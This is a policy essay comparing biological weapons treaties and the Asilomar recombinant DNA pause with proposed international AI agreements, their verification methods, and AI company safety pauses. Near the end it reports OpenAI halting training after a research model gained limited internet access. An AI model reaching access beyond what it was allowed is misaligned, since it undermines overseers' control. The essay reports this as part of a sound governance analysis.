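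Simplicity helped the BWC. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have survived war better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities, but that restraint collapsed after German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain retaliated against Berlin. A rule against any use of disease as a weapon makes that kind of accident less likely. The BWC's rule about development is less simple, because it permits the same work for defence.

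### What carries over to AI

The lesson most often drawn from the BWC is that an AI treaty should not rely on what governments report about themselves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) bases this lesson on the BWC's failure to detect the Soviet programme. The low-value explanation strengthens it. If the Soviet Union cheated to get a weapon that the United States considered almost useless, governments should expect at least as much temptation to cheat on a ban covering AI that might decide the balance of power.

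Klyman and Piliero's suggestion that the BWC could be a feasible model for AI, even without an inspection agency, is less convincing. The United States could risk being deceived in 1972 because it still had a nuclear arsenal. A country that stopped training frontier models while a rival secretly continued might have no comparable protection, especially if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Its leaders would probably refuse to sign an agreement to stop training without good evidence that the other side was complying.

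The BWC's history also suggests that verification is hard to add after a treaty is signed. Negotiators left inspections out in 1971, and members have tried and failed for more than thirty years to add them. By the time they tried, each government had secrets to protect, concessions to demand, and a veto over any change. This is a reason for caution about proposals to sign a general ban on dangerous AI now and add verification later, and it applies regardless of why states gave up biological weapons. However, demanding inspections in 1971 might have produced no treaty at all.

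The BWC can also serve as a model for banning particular uses of AI, even if nobody can define an "AI weapon" clearly enough to outlaw the whole category. Lamberth and Scharre think governments could prohibit specific military applications, as they did with blinding lasers, though a ban on all military AI would be as hopeless as a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. The laser ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power, much as the BWC's general purpose criterion restricts biological work according to its purpose. Similarly, a rule against machines that choose and kill human targets need not affect software that recognises images for a hospital.

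Whether such a ban would last depends on what governments would have to give up. They might readily agree not to release AI systems that teach amateurs to make weapons of mass destruction, because powerful states would gain more from the rule than they lost. This case most closely matches Meselson's argument about biological weapons. Governments would be more reluctant to give up autonomous weapons that win battles, and Lamberth and Scharre report that many armed forces already regard AI as "game-changing".

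Stigma will probably transfer less well to AI. People were disgusted by the use of poison and disease as weapons long before 1972, and Lamberth and Scharre trace the modern bans partly to ancient prohibitions on poison. Most people know AI as a useful product, so a treaty could not draw on similar revulsion against the whole technology. It might draw on revulsion against a particular use, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Rivals could not easily check whether a state was keeping a promise to avoid that use, but the state would have good reasons of its own to keep it.

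Lamberth and Scharre add that it can be easier to ban a weapon before armed forces come to depend on it. They count the BWC among these early bans. Several armies had already worked on biological weapons for decades, but the description still fits because few generals had built their war plans around them. The chance for an early ban may not last long for some military uses of AI, since commanders who have fought with a system will know what they would lose by giving it up.

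## Could a secret AI programme be hidden as the Soviet one was?

The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme because its plants looked civilian, its staff could not speak freely and no foreign government had a right to inspect. Western leaders who suspected the truth also had other matters to negotiate with Moscow. A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI model would have most of these advantages. But it would need many scarce chips and enough electricity for a small city, and outsiders can look for both.

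### Which Soviet advantages would carry over

Of the ways the Soviet programme was hidden, civilian cover is the most applicable to AI. A forbidden training run can use the same building, chips and engineers as a permitted one, and only the software differs. AI may even be easier to disguise than biology, because a training run leaves nothing outside the building comparable to the evidence that the Sverdlovsk anthrax left in its victims' bodies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests that rivals might infer a hidden model from surprising economic, scientific or military advances. By then, the model might already have done harm or given its owner an unfair lead.

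It is harder to say whether the staff would keep quiet. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development. Many of them publish, travel and know one another, so colleagues might notice if a hundred of the best disappeared from view, much as Soviet physicists noticed when American papers on fission stopped appearing.

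A secret AI project would also need far fewer people than the Soviet programme did. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres, but those workers may not know what the chips are used for.

The number of people involved could fall further as AI takes over research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. Inspectors could monitor these systems more closely than human researchers without raising the same legal objections, but they would first have to know where the systems were running.

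The other two Soviet advantages depend on governments. No country has a right to inspect another's data centres today, but a treaty could create that right. A president who suspected China of cheating might still keep quiet to protect a trade deal, much as Western leaders did with Gorbachev.

### How the proposed checks would work

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of checking an AI agreement into three jobs. Inspectors must make sure that known chips are being used within the rules, that newly made chips do not escape tracking, and that nobody has already hidden a large stock. The eight proposals the paper reviews focus most on known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips will be the first of these jobs to become impossible, because the computing power needed for a dangerous model is falling.

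#### Counting chips

Chip accounting would start at the factory, where inspectors could record each new chip before its maker sold it. This is possible because production is so concentrated; only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Buyers would declare where they kept their chips and report every sale, move or disposal. Inspectors would visit and check that randomly chosen chips were where their owners had declared them.

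Random checks work well when many chips are missing. If a country declares a million chips but has moved 100,000 of them to a secret site, an inspector who looks for 30 chips picked at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1,000 chips are gone, the inspector must look for about 3,000 to have a similar chance. Both figures assume that nobody can fake a chip's identity or return the missing chips before the visit.

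This method cannot find chips that a country never declared, and there is no international registry from which to estimate their number. The closest thing to one is a count by Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

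If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Every year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to search for. Chips hidden before tracking began would gradually matter less as they aged, unless developers learned to do much more with them.

#### Watching from outside

Analysts already use satellite images to monitor large data centres. They find candidate sites in building permits and company documents, then look for the cooling equipment that distinguishes a large data centre from a warehouse. The size of that equipment roughly indicates how much power the site uses. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, applies this method to sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. It reports that the images did not always match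 what the companies had announced, so outsiders can already catch some false or outdated statements.

Electricity records offer a second check. A data centre draws a large, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Inspectors would need the utilities' records, which a government hiding a programme could withhold or falsify. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so the records would identify places to visit but not show what was happening inside.

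#### Inspecting declared sites

At a declared data centre, inspectors would compare the building with its design, check the chips against the registry and install cameras to watch for changes. Nuclear inspectors already do the equivalent at nuclear sites, but no foreign inspectorate does this for AI.

Some arms control treaties have given inspectors broad access. Under START I, according to Wasil and colleagues, American and Soviet inspectors could stay permanently at certain sites and search any vehicle big enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. By contrast, the hosts of the 1991 visits to Biopreparat had months to prepare.

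No member has ever used its right to demand an inspection, as Scher notes. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, but governments may also be reluctant to make accusations that could prove wrong or invite retaliation. The same right in an AI treaty could also go unused.

#### Checking records of training runs

Inspectors who know that a building holds 50,000 chips still need to find out what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe a method that resembles a financial audit. The developer keeps its code, training data and snapshots of the model at different stages, and declares which jobs ran on which chips. Inspectors choose short stretches of the training at random and repeat them on computers they trust. If the records are accurate, repeating the training from one snapshot should produce approximately the next one.

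The developer might still have left something out of its declaration, so power meters would measure how much electricity the chips used. If the chips used much more than the declared jobs required, they were probably doing something else as well.

These records contain a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest analysing them on a computing cluster that both sides guard. The developer's data could go in, but only a small amount of information, such as a pass or fail result, could come out. That would ease the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified, that inspectors who see enough to verify a treaty also see too much other sensitive information.

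Some parts of a verification system exist, but a complete one is still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential model tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy organisation. A determined government might fabricate convincing records, and a small project could go undetected within the meters' margin of error. Chips could keep their own tamper-proof logs, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a hostile state. They calculate that replacing even 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

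#### Protecting people who talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects to people who report financial wrongdoing, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for exposing secret AI projects, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

Money and asylum help only those who can get a message out. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify an informant. Employees could compare their company's declarations with what they knew of its work. Both sides would agree in advance which secrets were off limits.

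Biopreparat had nothing like this. Pasechnik had to leave the country to tell anyone what he knew. But a government running a secret project could choose loyal people, keep them off the list of relevant employees and tell each of them very little, as Soviet officials did.

Inspectors also get useful tips from outside any formal programme. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. These agencies already watch foreign AI projects, and a treaty could make their work easier. From SALT I to New START, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring. Inspectors still need permission to visit the sites that tips identify.

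### What one defector in 16 years implies

The Soviet case allows a rough estimate of how likely an insider is to expose a secret AI project. The government set up Biopreparat in 1973, and Pasechnik defected in 1989. Alibek estimated that it had about 30,000 staff. If Pasechnik's is counted as the only conclusive insider disclosure in those 16 years, the rate was one per 480,000 person-years, or about 2 per million.

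A secret AI project that employed 1,000 people for two years would use 2,000 person-years. At the Soviet rate of one disclosure per 480,000 person-years, the chance of at least one disclosure would be about 0.4 percent.

This estimate assumes that all employees are equally likely to talk, that they decide independently, and that the rate stays constant. It also assumes that AI engineers would behave like Soviet biologists, which is doubtful. Soviet staff could rarely travel, and defectors risked prison and endangered their relatives. In a more open country, with rewards and legal protection, people might be far more willing to come forward. If the rate were 100 times higher, the expected number of disclosures would be 0.42 and the chance of at least one would be about 34 percent. The factor of 100 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

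The table shows results for different numbers of Soviet insiders. Wasil and colleagues put Biopreparat's staff at over 50,000, while Alibek gave about 60,000 for the whole programme. The lowest row is for a scenario in which only 10,000 people knew enough to give a conclusive account.

| Soviet insiders | Disclosures per million person-years | Chance of exposing the AI project at the Soviet rate | Chance at 100 times that rate |
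|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1.0 | 0.21% | 19% |
| 50,000 | 1.3 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 30,000 | 2.1 | 0.42% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 1.24% | 71% |

The staff estimate matters less than the fact that there was only one such defector, because a single event is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. With 30,000 insiders, a 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of exposure at the Soviet rate runs from about 0.01 percent to 2.3 percent. Even a 2.3 percent chance would deter few governments.

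A secret AI project would also be easier to hide if it had fewer staff. If automation cut the staff from 1,000 to 100, the chance of exposure at the higher rate would fall from 34 percent to about 4 percent. Whistleblower protection is among the easiest checks to introduce now, but it may become much less useful as automation reduces the number of staff.

These figures leave out partial leads, such as the suspicious information Western intelligence agencies had before Pasechnik defected. Similar leads about an AI project could justify an inspection if a treaty allowed one.

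The available studies of whistleblowers don't show what share of people who know something speak out, so better data would help. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that the typical whistleblower was middle-aged, well educated and successful within a large organisation. But all 30 people in the sample had spoken out, so it cannot show how many others knew something and stayed silent.

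### What electricity adds

Physical monitoring does not depend on anyone being brave enough to come forward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. That is about as much as 100,000 American homes use on average, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do more work but also draw more power. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips would need 200 megawatts.

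Koopmanschap and Barten report that a computer program tested on satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The project with 100,000 H100s would be 13 times the 10-megawatt threshold. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that threshold, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. Below it, there are many more candidates, and they look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings.

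If satellites and power records together had an even chance of finding the secret site, independent of what insiders did, the overall chance of exposure would rise from 0.4 percent to about 50 percent at the Soviet rate of disclosure, and from 34 percent to about 67 percent at the higher rate. The even chance is again an assumption, and a cautious one if nobody has tried to disguise the site.

A government that tried to disguise its site would have a better chance of keeping it secret. It might generate its own electricity, for example, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable amounts. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100s but do not rule it out. The chip count would not rule it out either, because about a million chips may be unaccounted for, enough to fill ten such sites. But disguising a site would take more builders, suppliers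 and officials, any of whom might reveal it.

Finding a data centre also does not prove that its owner has broken an agreement, because the site may only be running chatbots. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. James Lewis, a fellow at CEPA, describes the attack as a mistake and a warning about judging dual-use sites from a distance. He recalls that the factory was suspected of making biological weapons, but American officials said they had found an ingredient of nerve gas.

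Power monitoring also doesn't help detect small experiments. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret project would eventually need many more chips to learn which of its ideas worked at scale.

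A large secret AI project would therefore probably be easier to find than Biopreparat was, if it still needed tens of thousands of chips. A small one could be harder to find, because it would not have thousands of potential defectors or a conspicuous building. Which case is more relevant depends on how quickly the cost of developing dangerous capabilities falls.

### Whether to negotiate now

Lewis thinks calls for an international AI agreement are "premature". He believes arms control requires a shared sense of danger, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Soviet and American leaders, and he sees no sign of one. He expects negotiations to become harder with each new participant, and Russia, Europe and perhaps India would all want to join. He also warns that China might enter talks mainly to slow the United States. He writes that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits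 that covered American weapons but not its own.

His strongest technical point is that countries can limit missile exports by range and payload, but nobody understands AI well enough to set a limit that will last. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare support this. Four of them limit the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

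The draft with the lowest limit, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the clusters satellites can reliably find. It would therefore depend heavily on chip tracking, interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. According to the paper, whistleblowers would come forward because governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread.

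The Soviet programme suggests that fear of a rival might discourage AI researchers from exposing a secret project. Many Soviet weapons scientists believed that a rival had a secret project of its own. An AI researcher who believed the same might decide that exposing their own country's project would be more dangerous than keeping it secret.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who support early arms control, concede in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that it may be too early for formal limits. They recommend voluntary transparency measures for now, and want AI researchers to start inventing the tools that inspectors will need.

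The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no comparable measurement, because researchers cannot yet examine a model and produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept. Even with perfect knowledge of how a country trained a model, people might therefore still disagree about whether it had broken a rule against dangerous models.

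The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents a new initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape AI before today's choices limit later ones. For example, designers could add better security to the next generation of chips, but they cannot easily add it to the millions that customers already own.

Lewis makes a good case against drafting a detailed treaty now, but a weaker one against preparing for a treaty. If agreements follow crises, as his own example suggests, governments may suddenly want a treaty and have only the methods that engineers have already built and tested. Baker and colleagues estimate that little or no work was being done in early 2025 on most of the technical problems they list. Research, trial inspections and a chip registry would be useful preparation, and none requires agreement on a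 threshold.

Lewis also suggests that the world may never need an agreement specifically for AI, because AI is not a weapon and governments could amend existing treaties to cover its use in making weapons. But the existing treaty on biological weapons, the BWC, already forbids making them, with or without AI, and it has no inspectors to check compliance with an amendment.

### The American and Chinese statements of autumn 2026

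Lewis doubted that China was willing to discuss the risks of AI seriously. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on those risks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI.

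President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole field. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said he and Xi had agreed to use his term. The choice of term would matter in a treaty, because a limit on superintelligence in the usual technical sense would cover only systems far more capable than people.

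The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

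Each government can check whether the other is keeping two of these commitments. It will know whether the dialogue takes place, and it can test the incident channel by sending a message and seeing whether anyone answers. A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to do. But either country could keep both commitments while secretly training any model it wanted.

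The promise about military decisions would restrict what armed forces do, but outsiders have no way to check it. They cannot watch a foreign command centre, and even an inspector in the room might see only a person approving whatever the software recommended. Nobody can check the guardrails until the governments say what they are.

The BWC defined what it banned, so Britain and the United States could accuse Moscow of a specific breach. Neither government could use the 2026 statements to make a similar charge about a secret AI project.

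The dialogue could produce something easier to check without a treaty. For example, the two governments could exchange lists of their data centres above 10 megawatts and update them every year. Fujimoto and Benz recommend this kind of confidence-building measure. Unlike declarations under the BWC, much of each list could be checked against the other government's satellite images. The lists would not show what the chips were doing, but if a large data centre were missing, the other government could ask about that site.

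## Restraint in a field led by civilians

Treaties bind governments, but companies train nearly all frontier models and decide when to release them. Biology also has precedents for this situation. Scientists made rules for themselves, and funders and regulators then enforced them. These rules should be judged by whether they restrained civilians who had good reasons to press ahead, since nobody designed them to stop a hostile state.

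### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan through one of Berg's students, called him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment.

At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The scientists voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work. In July 1974, his small committee and four other researchers published a letter urging scientists everywhere to put off the most dangerous experiments until guidelines were in place. Peterson (2010) notes in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant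 DNA Research* that the nearest precedent was the physicists' agreement in 1940 to stop publishing work on fission.

Berg's committee had no power over anyone, but others supported it. One supplier of the necessary enzymes enclosed a notice that customers must not use them for the experiments in question. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the work. The British public was already anxious because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

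*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an AI safety institute, found that all scientists observed the pause, even those who disagreed with it. Informal promises had worked less well shortly before. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the government virologist Andrew Lewis had shared hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement on their use, and several of them broke it.

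### What the Asilomar conference agreed

The Academy sponsored an international conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the press. Most of the invited scientists were doing the research or considering it. The organisers invited one member of Science for the People, a radical group, but he could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested instead. The group sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, but the conference never formally discussed it.

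The participants argued for three days about risks that nobody could measure. They made progress once they began sorting the experiments by risk, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, also persuaded them to work with microbes weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and how the Department of Labor might regulate their workplaces. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to agree on something the next day.

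They voted by a show of hands, with four or five people opposed, including James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. They agreed that most research could resume under containment that matched its risk, but that a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory and scientists should not attempt them yet.

On February 28 a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in June 1976, after 48 biologists protested that an early draft was too lax.

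The NIH had no legal authority to regulate research, so it could impose conditions only on its own staff and the researchers it funded, but it funded most of the field. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines until the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had the FDA announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. A voluntary promise had become a condition of getting grants and selling medicines. The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, after further research made the worst fears look unlikely.

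### Why historians disagree about its success

In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, a historian of science, says people tell three incompatible stories about Asilomar. In one, it is a model of responsible self-government. In another, scientists disrupted their own work for no good reason. In the third, an elite protected itself from outside regulation.

The feared organisms never appeared, so nobody can tell whether the precautions would have stopped them. Grace adds that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers thought. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will stop for some months because of an uncertain danger, but much weaker evidence that they would have given up the field if the danger had proved real, since they badly wanted to get back to work.

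The scientists' motives are also in dispute. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes them as performing responsibility in public before anyone else could impose it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, accepts that this secured their freedom in the short run but argues that it eventually produced "reactive distrust". Most participants did not know that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Berg found out a few weeks before the conference and was horrified. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks the effort would have looked like a way of getting rich if the news had come out in time.

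The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret programme.

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, studied the first NIH guidelines and concluded that scientists can regulate themselves, despite later troubles with dangerous pathogens. But those guidelines were only partly self-regulation, because scientists wrote most of the rules while a government agency could cut off funding to anyone who broke them.

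### Biosafety levels and their AI counterparts

American laboratories now use four biosafety levels, which resemble the four grades of containment in the Asilomar statement. At level 1, staff work on an open bench and wash their hands afterwards. Level 2 adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that might release droplets. At level 3, air flows into the laboratory and not out of it. At level 4, staff work in an isolated area and use sealed suits or sealed cabinets.

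The biosafety levels come from CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the latest version of a manual first published in 1984. More than 200 specialists contributed to it. The manual is advisory, though funders and institutions can require labs to follow it. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, stresses that the level depends on an assessment of the work, so the same organism may need different precautions depending on what staff do with it and how much they handle.

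In September 2023 Anthropic adapted the idea in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 covered systems with no serious potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below it. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

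Biosafety mostly requires keeping microbes inside a building. An AI company wants the public to use its product, so it also has to control what millions of customers do with the model. Microbiologists know from long experience which organisms infect people, whereas an AI company relies on tests of a model that may be only weeks old.

Each AI company also writes its own safety rules. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind uses a list of "critical capability levels". In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Biologists have no similar option to work at a lower biosafety level because a competitor does.

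Self-assessment was a problem in biology too. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and another organiser, Maxine Singer, all noticed colleagues who thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. AI companies have the same reason to be biased, and much more money at stake.

### Pathogens, babies and mirror life

Biologists have found it harder to agree since Asilomar. In 2012, after an outcry over experiments on bird flu, 39 researchers voluntarily paused similar work. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two other respiratory diseases. The government lifted that pause in December 2017 and had a health department panel review the riskiest proposals instead. It announced broader rules in May 2024. A year later, just as they were due to take effect, President Trump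 ordered agencies to replace them and to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

The replacement came in the summer of 2026, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported it as a shutdown. A Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), gives the details. The government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment on any pathogen, whereas earlier rules covered only certain pathogens. An independent board will take over judging doubtful cases from the agency funding the work. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years.

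Even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation fear that the new rules' vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

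Officials can therefore stop research quickly by withholding money, but they have struggled to define what they want to stop. They also cannot use this method to stop scientists who do not need the money. The White House hopes to control privately funded work through a new law, which Congress would have to pass. In AI, almost all frontier research is private.

#### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, supposedly to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes pass to later generations, and scientists had been calling for a moratorium since 2015. Vermeer considers Asilomar a success but this case a failure, partly because other researchers knew of the work and did not stop it.

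He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Neither the regulations nor his colleagues' disapproval had prevented the births. Leading scientists openly opposed a new call for a global moratorium in 2019 because they thought it unhelpful. The American national academies and the World Health Organization later proposed conditions for such work but did not recommend a strict moratorium. The safety questions resembled those of 1975, but people also disagreed about the ethics of altering future generations, which is a disagreement that experiments cannot settle.

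The case is a warning for AI because one determined scientist was enough to break a norm that nearly everyone else was keeping. It also suggests that insiders need somewhere safe to report what they know.

#### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right glove. Scientists have made some of the opposite forms and might one day build a whole "mirror" bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 researchers, several of whom had worked towards building one, warned in *Science* that existing organisms might have no defence against it. They asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

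This is an unusually early call for restraint. By the time of the original Asilomar meeting, scientists could already make what they feared. The new American policy bans federal funding for mirror life, but no government has outlawed it, and some scientists think a ban is premature. When about 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the original meeting's anniversary, mirror life was one of five broad themes. Cobb, who attended, says the group was too varied to adopt a common position on any of them. It published 27 statements, each of which needed support from at least a tenth of the participants.

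Cobb concludes from mirror life that people should decide whether to develop a technology before anyone can sell it. He thinks it is already too late to do much about AI. That is too pessimistic, since governments imposed drug licensing on an industry that was already selling drugs. But he is right that scientists can give up mirror bacteria with little loss, because no company depends on them.

### Pauses in AI

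The closest AI counterpart to Berg's letter appeared in March 2023. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, which had held an AI conference at Asilomar in 2017, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including leading AI scientists, but no major laboratory stopped.

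Berg's letter had fewer than a dozen signatories at first, but it had an advantage because they were the people doing the experiments, and they began by giving up their own. Most of those who signed the AI letter had no frontier training run to stop. They were also asking companies to let rivals catch up and asking investors to wait, whereas a biologist in 1974 mainly risked losing time and credit for a discovery.

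Anthropic had made a promise that was closer to Berg's. Under its original policy, it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its argument for a pause that several laboratories could verify, which the Council on Foreign Relations has quoted, helps explain the change. Anthropic argued that if one company stops and the rest continue, the world may be no safer and the careful company loses its influence.

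The argument is reasonable, but every company in a race can make it, and if all of them accept it, none will stop first. Berg gave up his experiment alone in the early 1970s, and his example partly led to the wider pause. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

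OpenAI has since shown that a leading company can stop briefly without waiting for the others. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In late September, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests.

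OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and followed an incident. It was more like a laboratory closing for repairs after a leak than like the recombinant DNA pause, in which scientists stopped for about seven months before anything had gone wrong. It was still a real sacrifice that no law required, but OpenAI alone decided when the problem was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to resume.

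### Outside assessors and state laws

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

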